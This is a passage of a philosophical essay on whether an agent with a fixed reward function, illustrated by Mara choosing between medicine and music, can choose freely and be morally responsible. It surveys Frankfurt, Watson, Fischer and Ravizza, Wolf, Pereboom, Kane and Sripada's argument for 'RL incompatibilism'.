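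Holton and colleagues argue that stubbornness about goals is often useful because it saves thought and protects long-term goals from passing temptations. In one study they review, people worked towards a chosen goal while the values of all the available goals kept changing. The participants increasingly ignored changes in the value of the alternatives, but they continued to respond when their own goal lost value. If Mara is like them, she might overlook a rise in doctors' pay for years and still notice at once that her hand hurts.

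A chosen goal can also motivate people when their original reasons are too abstract to guide them from moment to moment. Holton and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may join a game of football to get exercise or see their friends, but once the game starts, they want to win. Mara could similarly choose music to break a tie and soon care about getting a phrase right. This resembles Schmidtz's distinction between choosing an end and pursuing it, except that Mara's objective did not favour the end she chose.

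But the goals in these experiments were small. A student who stuck with her restaurant wasted a few steps, and people may behave differently when a goal could waste years of their lives.

### Goals that become identities

In an online discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, one contributor uses a choice between skiing and a weekend at home to describe how people might settle on much larger goals. The difficulty is deciding whether comfort matters more than an active life, not predicting which option would be more pleasant. People keep redescribing the options until one feels right. If they settle on skiing, they come to see "warm and cozy" as "lazy and boring", and being cold as a chance to practise resilience.

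On this account, people choose *life goals* in the same way. They pick the life that they feel most satisfied to commit to now, which is not necessarily the one that they predict will satisfy them most. The life they pick becomes part of who they think they are. A life goal may start as a way of meeting a person's needs, but she comes to identify with the goal more than with the needs, and the goal can then stop meeting them.

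This would explain why Mara kept playing after she injured her hand, when music was worth 40 and medicine 81. By then she thought of herself as a musician and no longer cared much about what else might bring more reward. But the account rests on introspection, and the contributor admits that redescribing one's options also makes it easy to rationalise.

The account also does more than settle ties. Mara's objective clearly favoured medicine after the injury, so if her identity kept her in music, she acted against her objective. Claim 2 would then be false even when one career is clearly best. If her needs are her objective, she can have a fixed objective and stop aiming at it.

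### Picking and choosing

In a 1977 paper, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from *picking*, which is what a shopper does when she takes one of several identical cans of soup. If Mara becomes a doctor the way the shopper takes a can, her choice seems arbitrary, and an arbitrary choice is not obviously a free one. Westcott's surveys also suggest that choices between equal options feel the least free.

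Unlike the cans, which are the same in every way that matters to the shopper, medicine and music differ in almost everything except their total. Mara might become a doctor because she wants to heal people, which is a good reason, but she had equally good reasons to become a musician. She therefore has no reason for choosing medicine over music, which is the choice her objective left open. Chang's theory tries to fill this gap by letting Mara create a reason, but only once she has committed herself.

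Bratman's theory suggests also looking at the years after the choice. Going by the same surveys, Mara may feel little freedom while she is stuck between two careers, and a lot once she is carrying out a plan she settled on herself.

Because medicine and music tie, the argument that Mara chose medicine only as a means also fails. Claim 4 concerns what someone chooses because it serves her objective. Mara's objective explains why she didn't choose a career worth 60, but not why she chose medicine over music. She would have rejected medicine if it had been worth 80. But just as a renter can rule out flats she can't afford and still choose one for reasons other than its price, Mara can require a career to score well enough and still enter medicine for its own sake.

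However, exact ties must be very rare. If music gave 8.11 a year instead of 8.1, it would be worth 81.1, and Mara's objective would single it out. Near-ties are more common, especially because people's estimates are rough. If her estimate of each career varies by 5 from day to day, two careers that differ by 1 will often switch order. An intention would then keep her from changing her plans each time they did.

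But near-ties are least likely when the choice matters most. If one career were worth 81 and the other 70, and Mara did not know which was which, she could expect 75.5 by picking now. It would be worth spending up to eight months to find out, compared with six weeks when the values were 82 and 80. A person choosing her life's work usually has a lot to gain from looking further, and once she has finished, one option will usually seem at least slightly better.

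Raz and Chang would say that many important choices stay hard even then, because the goods in a doctor's life and a musician's have no common measure. That fits the experience of people who have thought for years about what to do and would not change their minds for a small raise. But a single-number objective excludes this one kind of gap. Explaining Mara's freedom this way requires replacing the sum that came to 81 with a standard under which two lives can be neither ranked nor equal.

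## Testing the choice against accounts of freedom

Mara has not chosen the standard by which she ultimately judges her goals, however she comes by them. Many philosophers think her choice of goals can still be free. On their accounts, a choice is free if it stands in the right relation to a person's other desires, her values or her reasons.

To test this, take Mara's original rewards of 10 a year for medicine after training and 7 for music. Suppose that 4 of the 10 come from a doctor's status and 6 from healing people. Medicine is worth 81 to her with the status, but only 0.81 × 60 = 48.6 without it. Music brings her no status and is worth 70, so she would choose medicine only because of the status. Mara knows this, and although she wants status, she also wants not to be moved by it.

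### Being moved by the desire one wants

Harry Frankfurt built an account of free will on conflicts of this kind. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes *first-order desires*, which are desires to do something, from *second-order desires*, which are desires to have or not have some other desire. A person's *will* is the desire that actually moves her to act. She has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

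Not every second-order desire is a volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug, so that he understands them better, without wanting the craving to make him take it.

An agent without second-order volitions is a *wanton*, meaning that it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. Animals and very young children are wantons, but a wanton can also reason well about how to get what it wants without asking whether to want it. The learner that compared 81 with 70 fits this description because it evaluated careers but not its own motives.

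Three addicts with the same irresistible craving illustrate the account. The first hates the craving and fights it, but always loses. The second is a wanton, who takes the drug without caring which desire moves him. The third is delighted to be an addict and would renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks that none of them has a free will, because none could have had a different will. But the willing addict still takes the drug *of his own free will*, because he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by.

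If status draws Mara into medicine, she resembles the first addict, though the pull on her is weaker. If she manages to disregard status, she chooses music, and her will is the one she wanted.

To meet this condition, a learning agent needs to represent its own motives, prefer some to others, and have some influence over which ones it acts on. A fixed objective can give it a reason to develop all three abilities. Suppose Mara learns from older doctors that the pleasure of status lasts about five years. Medicine is then worth about 61.9, less than music. But she has wanted status since childhood, so the attraction may not weaken right away. Her objective gives her a reason to want the attraction not to move her, and perhaps to stay away from dinners with surgeons until she has decided. Frankfurt sets no limits on why people form second-order volitions, so hers counts even though it serves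 her objective.

The willing addict is even more useful to someone defending a fixed objective. Suppose Mara's reward function made her love of music irresistible. If she wholeheartedly wanted to be moved by that love, she would play of her own free will.

But Frankfurt says that only people who secure the match between their will and their second-order volitions have freedom of the will itself. Someone who realises that the two match only by luck will feel that she lacks this freedom. If a reward function Mara never chose produced both her love of music and her approval of it, she might well see the match as luck.

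### Valuing and wanting

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a second-order desire should have any special authority. It is only another desire, so adding it to a conflict doesn't settle which desire should prevail. Mara could want status, want not to be moved by that desire, and not care which of the two prevails. She would then be a wanton about her second-order desires.

Frankfurt had recognized that the orders of desire could go on forever. He answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary if it means only that the person stops asking. He argues that if decisive commitment is enough, higher-order desires are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. He adds that people deciding what to do usually ask which course is most worth taking, not which desire they want to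 be moved by.

Watson replaces the orders of desire with a distinction between *valuing* and *desiring*. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the ends and principles that she would give, when calm and not deceiving herself, as those of a good and defensible life. She judges what she should do from these values and her beliefs about the facts, and she acts freely to the extent that these judgments move her.

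Upbringing can produce desires that fail this test. Someone may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family only because her parents taught her to, even though she sees no good reason to stay. Mara's desire for status may also come from her upbringing.

A learner with a single score has trouble meeting this condition in more than a trivial way, because what it judges best is also what attracts it. Watson remarks that God, as traditionally conceived, has only one source of motivation, judgment, and that animals also have only one, appetite. A reward maximiser has one source too, but the mathematics doesn't show whether it is judgment or appetite.

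The condition requires that an agent's judgment of an option can differ from how strongly the option attracts it. A learner with both habits and plans has something like this, since its stored values may lag behind its calculations, but both estimate the same reward. De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism meets the condition better. Mara can enjoy being admired, conclude that the enjoyment is misleading evidence about basic value, and go into music because of that conclusion.

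One might object that Mara's parents shaped her values as much as they shaped her desires. Watson replies that nobody can stand back from all her values at once, because she has to criticise any of them from the standpoint of others. Mara can question her respect for doctors by appealing to her love of music, and question her love of music by appealing to something else, so none of these values has to stay fixed for life.

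### Responding to reasons

Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes two kinds of control. *Regulative control* requires alternatives that a person could really have taken. *Guidance control* requires only that she guide her actions as free agents do. A learner driver who turns right has guidance control of the car even if her instructor would have used his own controls to force a right turn had she tried to go left. Fischer holds that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

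In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a 1998 book chapter, Fischer and Ravizza say that a person has this control when her action comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that actually produced the action. In their final version, the process must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and be able to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least some circumstances. To test this, one keeps the process the same and varies the reasons. The process is her own if she sees herself as the agent of the behaviour it produces, as Ovenden puts the requirement in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018).

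Mara easily passes simple versions of the test. If medical training took five years instead of two, medicine would be worth 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59, and she would choose music.

A critic could say that she responds only to reward. Suppose she discovers that a treatment she would have to give as a doctor harms patients. If this lowers the reward of a year in medicine from 10 to 7, medicine is worth 56.7 and she chooses music. But if her reward function does not include harm to patients, medicine stays at 81. She would understand that the treatment does harm, and she could predict that some patients would sue, but the harm itself would not affect her choice. A value learner can therefore respond only to reasons that its reward function reflects, directly or through their consequences.

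Even in the first version, the critic may insist that Mara cares about the drop in reward and not about the patients. Offering her a pill that would stop the harm from troubling her, but leave the patients no better off, could settle this. If she aims at the reward signal, she should take the pill and go into medicine. She is responding to the patients only if she judges possible futures by her present reward function and that function counts the harm itself. In that case she should refuse the pill, because the patients would still suffer.

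Responsiveness also depends on how an agent learns. A planner can change course as soon as it hears that circumstances have changed, but an agent acting from habit, like Rigoli's lever-pressing rats, has to experience the new result first. By this test, Mara may have more control over her choice of career than over whether she sits down to practise on a particular Tuesday.

Critics of Fischer and Ravizza have also described people who respond to reasons in general but could not have recognised the particular reason they acted against. It seems unfair to hold these people responsible, though they meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions.

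### Being able to recognise what is good

Susan Wolf (1987) describes a more thorough failure of this kind in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, grows up at his father's side and comes to admire him. As an adult, he has people imprisoned and tortured on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and he approves of his desires when he reflects on them. He seems to meet Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

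Wolf thinks that requiring JoJo to have created the self from which he acts would demand something no one can do, since whatever part of a person questions her upbringing is also a product of it. She instead requires *sanity* in a special sense, meaning the ability to know what one is doing and to recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, including what is right and wrong in it. Sanity is not a further kind of control, so a person may only need to be a certain way, even if she had no say in it.

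Her argument relies on readers sharing her reaction to JoJo. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on people's reactions do not seem to support it. That weakens the example, though people who blame JoJo might be wrong, or might not believe that he is unable to see anything wrong with torture.

A fixed objective can meet this condition, because the condition depends on what the objective enables a person to recognize, not on who selected it. Both careers are good, so Mara doesn't have to know which is better. She does have to be able to appreciate what is good in each, and she can, because healing and music both move her apart from any status they bring. Suppose instead that her parents had trained her to find only status rewarding. She could choose medicine and learn every fact about illness, but she couldn't appreciate what is good about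 the career, because a patient's pain would matter to her only as an opportunity to be admired for relieving it.

The condition also requires something to be good independently of her objective. If "good" just meant whatever the objective favours, JoJo would meet the condition, because he can recognise what his own objective favours. A fixed-objective model does not include an independent standard, so anyone using Wolf's account has to add one.

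### A fixed aim as a condition of choosing

On the accounts so far, freedom is compatible with a fixed objective. Constitutivists make the bolder claim that action requires an aim or standard. *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch, 2011) describes constitutivism as a family of views whose proponents hope to ground norms in what is constitutive of action and agency. Someone who ignores the rules of chess has stopped playing, rather than playing badly, and constitutivists think action depends on its aim or standard in the same way. On this view, Mara would not be choosing at all without such an aim, so removing it could not make her choice freer.

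Velleman thinks this aim is to make sense of what one is doing. On his view, Mara chooses actions she can make sense of, given her character and her past. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, notes that until 2004 Velleman placed this aim below the level of the person, so Mara need not have it in mind. Christine Korsgaard thinks that to act is to constitute oneself. In her view, Mara makes herself into a single agent by living by principles she can endorse, such as those of a doctor, instead of acting on whichever impulse is strongest.

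Neither aim favours one career over the other, because Mara could make sense of herself and become a unified agent as either a doctor or a musician.

In 2006, David Enoch objected to constitutivism by asking why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks the constitutive aim. If told that it isn't really acting, it can answer that it is happy to "shmact". The rules of chess bind only someone who has a reason to play, and the rules can't supply that reason. The same seems true of agency. Constitutivists could appeal instead to the aim of some wider activity that includes both agents and shmagents, but Enoch could then imagine a creature that doesn't care about that aim either.

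Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the largest jurisdiction, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to play are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth her time, but nobody can suspend her agency to consider whether there is a reason to be an agent, because looking for reasons is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent that argues its case is therefore already acting as an agent. People can stop being agents, for instance by taking a sleeping pill, but if they do so for a reason, they exercise agency in doing it.

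This is a convincing reply to the shmagent as an opponent in a debate, but it shows less about authority. Being unable to leave a prison doesn't give anyone a reason to approve of its rules. Ferrero himself says agency may turn out to be unable to justify itself. Other defenders don't rest the case on inescapability. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides are wrong about where the constitutive norm gets its authority. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent.

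Mara needs to know only whether a fixed aim takes away a freedom she would otherwise have, so her problem doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. If nobody can choose without a fixed aim, having one doesn't take away any such freedom.

But a reward function probably could not be such an aim. The aims Velleman and Korsgaard describe are formal, meaning that every agent has them and they leave open what the agent pursues in life. Someone whose reward function had Mara's numbers for music and medicine the other way round would also be an agent, so neither set of numbers can be part of what choosing is.

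A defender could say that the constitutive part is the rule "maximise expected reward", which is the same for everyone. That rule is formal enough, but it doesn't rank any options on its own. Medicine ranks above music only when the rewards and the discount factor are added, and these are what threaten Mara's sense that she decides what to care about.

Gershman's rule of choosing goals by expected surprise comes closer, since it has no built-in preference for any career. But an agent that selected goals by value would also be choosing, so following this rule isn't what makes something a choice either.

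If the model is right, Mara's reward function shares one feature of agency, because she will use the function even when she considers whether it is a good one. But this makes the function inescapable for her, not for agents in general.

Even if every choice requires a standard, it also doesn't follow that the same standard lies behind every choice. Mara may need a fixed standard whenever she chooses and still have different ones at twenty and at fifty. Constitutivism supports claim 3, that people are learning agents whose objective is fixed, only if the objective is as minimal as making sense of oneself.

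### Does it matter where the objective came from?

Evolution and upbringing presumably gave Mara her reward function. It might seem worse if another person had designed it. Derk Pereboom uses this reaction against compatibilism in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each of his four cases, a man called Plum murders someone for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that Frankfurt, Fischer and Ravizza, and other compatibilists propose.

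- Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and then left him alone.
- His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- He is an ordinary person in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

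The same series of cases can be applied to Mara, and her sums are the same in each. A government short of doctors might have produced the 4 units she gets from status by adjusting her brain while she deliberates, by designing her before birth, or by paying her parents to praise doctors at every meal. Or she might get those units because evolution made people enjoy respect.

Some compatibilists accept that a manipulated person can be responsible. Frankfurt says that if someone deliberately makes another person a willing addict, the two may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. Similarly, if two people, each unaware of the other, flick separate switches that turn on the same light, each is fully responsible for the light, though neither is solely responsible. In 2008, Michael McKenna worked through Pereboom's series of cases in reverse, starting with the ordinary person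 in a deterministic world. He argued that it isn't obvious that this person lacks responsibility, so if the cases are alike, it isn't obvious that Plum lacks it in the first case.

Other compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. Alfred Mele suggests one with his example of Ann and Beth in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things too, until her dean hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. Ann and Beth now have very similar minds, but the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to control what she thinks and wants. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in a way that Beth isn't. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition can support the same verdict, since Beth has had no chance to take responsibility for how she now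 decides.

A newborn has no values to override, so on Mele's view, a designer who acted before Mara's birth would not have treated her as the dean treated Beth.

Continued interference, unlike a one-time design, could stop Mara from responding to her reasons. If the government designed her once and then left her alone, she can still switch to music after she learns from her season in the orchestra that it is worth 90. But if officials can still adjust her brain, they can raise the reward for status from 4 to 6, which makes medicine worth 0.81 × 120 = 97.2. If they did this whenever music caught up with medicine, nothing she learned about music could change her choice.

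A past designer's intentions seem to matter much less. Two Maras could have identical reward functions and identical histories from birth onwards, even if a government designed one and chance produced the other. They would be equally able to question their desire for status, learn about music and change their minds. P. F. Strawson argued that we stop treating someone as responsible because of something particular about her, such as a delusion, and never because we have accepted that causes determine what everybody does. Neither Mara has any such incapacity, though the first could reasonably resent the government.

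Pereboom would say that neither of them deserves praise or blame for her choice. Galen Strawson reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that nobody is ultimately responsible for the way she is. But a person can ask whether her career is really her own choice without asking whether she deserves credit for it, and the conditions below mainly concern the first question.

| Account | Condition | What a learning agent needs | Does Mara meet it? |
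| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frankfurt | The desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by | Preferences about its own motives and some influence over them | Yes if she resists status, no if it draws her into medicine |
| Watson | Her judgment of what is worth doing moves her | Judgments that can differ from what attracts it | The same, if she sees no value in status |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Her own process of deciding responds to reasons | A reward function that registers those reasons, and an ability to plan | Yes, if harm to patients counts with her |
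| Wolf | She can recognise what is good | Sensitivity to a good that does not depend on its objective | Yes, if there is such a good |
| Velleman and Korsgaard | She has the aim that makes choosing possible | An aim that every agent shares | Yes, but her reward function is not that aim |
| Mele | Nobody bypassed her control over her own values | A history without such interference | Yes, unless someone altered her values later |

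## Facing the argument that a fixed reward function rules out responsibility

Mara can respond to a treatment's harm to patients only if that harm affects her reward, directly or through its consequences. Suppose she is now a doctor and the harm doesn't affect her reward. Giving the treatment yields a reward of 10 a year, while refusing would yield 7. She knows the treatment harms her patients, and she gives it anyway. Most of us would blame her. But she did not choose her reward function, and it is hard to see how she could have decided differently with that function.

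In a May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada argued that no agent with a fixed reward function is truly responsible for what it does. Sripada, who works in philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, calls this view *RL incompatibilism*, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. He counts an agent as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. As of July 2026, his list of publications included no paper on the argument, and nobody seems to have published a reply. Any unattributed objections below therefore don't come from a published source.

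### Cheese and grapes

Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes, with cheese yielding, say, 10 and grapes 0. The agent might still end up with grapes by accident, or because it wrongly believes that a path leads to cheese. But an agent that acts *knowingly* has an accurate value function, and one that acts *competently* makes no mistakes, so an agent that does both can choose only what leads to cheese.

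Now replace cheese with harming people and grapes with helping them. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that acts knowingly and competently can select only what its reward function favours.
2. An agent cannot revise its reward function by learning, because that function supplies the standard for learning.
3. An agent with a bad reward function therefore cannot knowingly and competently do good instead, and cannot learn its way to a better function.
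4. An agent in that position is not responsible for acting badly.

The second premise reflects how machine learning works in general. A learning algorithm adjusts some quantities, such as value estimates, to score better on an objective function. Marking an exam against an answer key can reveal mistakes in the students' answers but not in the key. Similarly, the cheese agent can discover that a path leads to less cheese than it expected, but no result could show it that cheese deserves less than 10.

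Sripada offers the last step as an intuition about the case and does not derive it from a theory of responsibility.

Sripada (2025), in *It Is Impossible to Be Morally Responsible for Irrationality*, argues that, given a certain picture of how human agents work, such an agent is not responsible even for its mistakes. He claims that people who act against their own sincerely held aims always suffer from a serious kind of ignorance, for which they cannot be to blame. If both arguments succeed, such an agent is not responsible for what it does, whether its decision process works or fails.

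### Becoming attached to a football team

Nobody is born with a reward for the Detroit Lions, an American football team, yet some people care about the team for decades. Sripada explains this by a *reward attachment process*. In his example, a person starts with an innate basis for attachment, which includes the company of his father and friends and displays of athletic skill. These come together on the afternoons he spends watching the Lions. The team then becomes a *reward object*, which produces reward signals in his brain from then on.

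Sripada thinks latent variable learning can give a decent first account of how this happens. In such learning, an agent infers a hidden factor that would explain why several things keep occurring together. By a "prespecified reward function", he therefore means a fixed basis that directs which things around her a person becomes attached to, which is looser than a fixed list of rewards.

This helps the fixed-objective model explain a case it had handled badly, in which Mara kept playing music after she injured her hand, although medicine would have brought her more reward. If years of company and growing skill had attached her to music, playing could have become rewarding enough in itself to explain why she stayed. Sripada also says that the reward function establishes what an agent seeks for its own sake, so her attachment would make music a final goal. But unless a defender of the model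 can say in advance what creates an attachment and how strong it will be, citing Mara's attachment only redescribes her behaviour.

Attachment does not show that Mara chose her final goal. She can choose to join an orchestra, perhaps hoping to come to love it, but whether she becomes attached to it depends on a basis she did not choose.

### Changes that leave the function in place

The cheese agent would seem unfree even in a larger world. Sripada accepts that a complex learning agent can deliberate, plan and control its impulses, but a larger world only gives the agent more routes to cheese. If it faces a thousand doors instead of two, it still can't knowingly and competently pick one that leads only to grapes.

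Adding randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 probability of doing what it has learned to do and otherwise does the opposite. This makes the agent harder to predict but gives it no more control. If Mara withheld the harmful treatment on one day in ten for no reason, she would not become more responsible for giving it on the other nine.

The agent could also learn its reward function using a higher-order one. Sripada replies that the higher-order function is also fixed in advance, and limits which lower-order function the agent can knowingly and competently select. Gershman's model faced the same regress.

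A more promising idea is to give the agent a *formal* target, such as "do whatever morality requires", and let it work out what that means. Sripada supposes that the agent starts with the principle that it may deceive others when doing so serves its interests. It then asks, as Kant recommended, whether it could rationally will this principle as a universal law. It finds that it couldn't, and adopts a principle against such deception. Moral reasoning has changed what the agent does without changing its target.

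Sripada responds by describing an agent whose formal target is "do whatever your selfish interests require". This agent can follow the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion, but the conclusion will not motivate it. It can't knowingly and competently act on the new principle when doing so would harm its own interests.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the ability to reason about morality is enough for responsibility. It is weaker as an argument about the agent with the moral target, because that agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them. The possibility of a selfish agent doesn't take this ability away, and shows at most that the moral agent was lucky.

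The last proposal compares the reward function with the beliefs a person starts with. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. They then make ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The evidence multiplies each person's odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so both end up more than 99% confident. As long as neither starts at 0 or 1, enough evidence will bring their probabilities close together. Perhaps agents with different reward functions would also converge on the right aims if they had enough experience.

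Sripada objects that this compares the wrong things. Beliefs change as a person learns, so they correspond to value estimates and policies, which also change. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores the beliefs. One such rule, the Brier score, penalises the squared difference between a probability and the truth. If a hypothesis is true, a person who gave it a probability of 0.9 loses 0.1² = 0.01, and a person who gave it 0.2 loses 0.8² = 0.64. Evidence changes people's beliefs but not the scoring rule. A learner that instead gained points for being wrong would use the same evidence to move away from the truth.

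De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism treats reward signals as evidence, but this doesn't restore the comparison. If the basic value an agent tries to estimate were bad, better estimates would only make the agent better at doing harm.

### Kane's undetermined efforts

Robert Kane thought that randomness could contribute to responsibility if it occurred in the right place. Kane was a *libertarian* about free will, meaning he believed that people have free will and that they could not have it if determinism were true. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he argued that some of our choices are *self-forming actions*, by which we help make ourselves who we are.

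In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants both to stop and get help and to get to her meeting. Kane supposed that this conflict makes the outcome undetermined, because she is making two efforts at once and each hinders the other. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. He compared her to a man who angrily brings his arm down on a glass tabletop. Even if it is a matter of chance whether the glass breaks, he is responsible if it does, because he was trying to break it.

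Critics object that this leaves the choice to luck. Another woman with exactly the same past and efforts might have gone to the meeting, and nothing about the two women would explain the difference. Kane accepted that nothing would, but denied that this made either woman less responsible.

His proposal differs from Sripada's random agent, in which chance interferes with a decision the agent's values already favour. But it is hard to see how an agent with one reward function could make two sincere efforts. If stopping is worth 12 to the businesswoman and going on is worth 10, then on the model, her effort to get to the meeting is an effort to do the worse thing by her only standard, and she would be making a mistake if she succeeded.

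The exception is a tie. Sripada's first premise leaves this open, since an agent whose reward function favours neither of two options can competently choose either. Suppose music and medicine are both worth 81 to Mara, and her choice between them is undetermined. If she picks music and becomes attached to it over the following years, her choice will have helped to form what she later finds rewarding. This would be something like a self-forming action in an agent with a fixed basis for attachment. It would not help the doctor who gets 10 for harming patients and 7 for refusing, because those options don't tie.

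### Van Inwagen and Strawson

Philosophers had already argued that nobody is responsible for anything, or that nobody would be in a deterministic world. Sripada thinks his own argument doesn't need the most disputed assumptions of those earlier ones.

Peter van Inwagen's *Consequence Argument*, from *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), concerns determinism. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together imply everything Mara does. She has no choice about the distant past or the laws, and none about what they imply, so she has no choice about what she does. The argument depends on a rule for passing on the lack of a choice:

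*If nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the fact that p implies q, then nobody has a choice about q.*

Sripada's argument needs no claim about determinism, the distant past or the laws of nature. The cheese agent might live in a world full of chance and still be able to choose only one kind of thing knowingly and competently. But his argument can take a form similar to van Inwagen's. Mara has no choice about her reward function. She also has no choice about the fact that, with this function, she will give the harmful treatment if she acts knowingly and competently. So she has no choice about the fact that she will give it if she acts knowingly and competently. Anyone who rejects van Inwagen's rule of inference will want a reason to accept the similar rule Sripada needs here.

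Galen Strawson's *Basic Argument* doesn't depend on determinism either. Mara does what she does because of the way she is, including her desires and her principles of choice. Strawson argues that she is truly responsible for what she does only if she is truly responsible for the way she is. She would have to have chosen to be that way, and that choice would have to rest on earlier desires and principles for which she was also responsible, and so on without end. Nobody can complete such a series, so Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything.

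Many philosophers reject Strawson's claim that responsibility for an action requires responsibility for the desires behind it. Sripada says he avoids this claim, and none of his numbered steps contains it. But his conclusion covers every agent with a fixed reward function, including those whose reward functions are good. Suppose Mara's reward function penalized harming patients so heavily that she could never knowingly and competently do it. Susan Wolf argued in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) that a person who cannot help doing the right thing for the right reasons can still deserve praise. If Wolf is right, being unable to choose otherwise does not by itself rule out responsibility.

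Sripada could reply that the good Mara deserves no credit because she was lucky to have a good reward function. This reply would extend the argument to good agents, but it assumes that people deserve no credit for what they owe only to luck, which is very close to Strawson's premise. Without that assumption, the argument may excuse agents with bad reward functions, but it gives no reason to withhold praise from agents with good ones.

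### What "competently" rules out

On one reading, the first premise is true by definition, because acting competently just means choosing whatever brings the most reward. Read that way, the premise doesn't establish what the agent is able to do. A strong chess player who loses to her daughter on purpose makes bad moves by the standards of chess, but she is in full control of them.

A defender of the premise can point out that the chess player has a second standard, since she wants her daughter to enjoy the game, while the cheese agent has only its reward function. If the agent took the grapes, that would be more like a slip of the tongue than a sacrifice of cheese for something it cared about more. On this reading, the premise is a substantive claim that the agent's decision process, when working properly, cannot lead it to take the grapes.

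But something similar is true of many people we consider responsible. A kind woman with no reason to hurt her cat could not calmly decide to torture it while her judgment was working normally. We don't usually think this makes her less free, or that somebody forces her to be gentle. This inability seems to excuse an agent only when its aims are bad and it cannot improve them, so the argument depends mostly on its second premise.

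That premise is true of learning in the strict sense, but Mara might change her reward function in other ways, and doing so might even score higher on her existing function. Suppose hospitals can detect a lack of conscience, and she expects 12 a year from a post that requires a conscience but only 10 without one. She could take a pill that made harming patients deeply unpleasant to her. She would then have knowingly and competently replaced her reward function. Sripada could reply that the old function still controlled the change, since staying as she was would have scored higher if the post had brought her only 9. This reply limits what the case achieves, but the case still shows that a function can be immune to learning without being beyond the agent's control.

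Which abilities matter is also debatable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone responsible involves, roughly, crediting her with certain powers and capacities and seeing her behaviour as arising from them in the right way. In the usual case of impaired control in addiction, as described in the same encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, a person sincerely wants to quit but cannot get herself to do it. The cheese agent has the opposite problem, because it is very good at getting what it aims for but cannot choose that aim.

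Sripada's earlier work suggests that the first of these may be enough. *Self-Expression* (2015) defends the view that people are responsible for actions that express their deep selves, which consist of what they care about. If an agent's reward function determines what it cares about, then an agent that knowingly and competently follows the function seems to express its deep self very fully.

### A function too general to excuse

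A reward function can rule out good conduct almost completely or barely at all. Suppose two doctors both give the harmful treatment, but one gets reward only from other people's suffering, while the other gets it from money, company and respect, as many people probably do. The second doctor gets a reward of 10 for giving the treatment and 7 for refusing. If her colleagues despised anyone who gave it, and this reduced her reward by 5, she would get only 5 for giving it and would refuse.

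The first doctor would do harm in nearly any circumstances, and her reward function explains why. The second doctor would have behaved well in many ordinary hospitals, so her reward function helps to explain what she does only in combination with her colleagues and everything she has learned. It would seem odd for her to excuse herself by saying that she was born to like company and respect.

Sripada can answer that her function still favours the treatment in her actual circumstances, and that she chose neither the function nor all of the circumstances. This is true, but the excuse now depends on everything that shaped her. Sripada sees the clear, concrete target of his argument as an advantage. A more general fixed function explains less by itself, and makes the argument more like the older ones about the distant past or the origins of character.

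His attachment process makes this more pressing, because a person whose basis includes company and displays of skill could become attached to a football team, a surgical unit or a gang of safecrackers. Since the same basis allows such different lives, it is much less of an excuse than a function that rewards only cruelty.

### Whether people are built this way

Sripada says that whether people are reinforcement learners is an open empirical question. In other work, including *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025), he argues that they are. De Font-Reaulx summarises valuationism as the view that minds carry simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour and do not depend on concepts.

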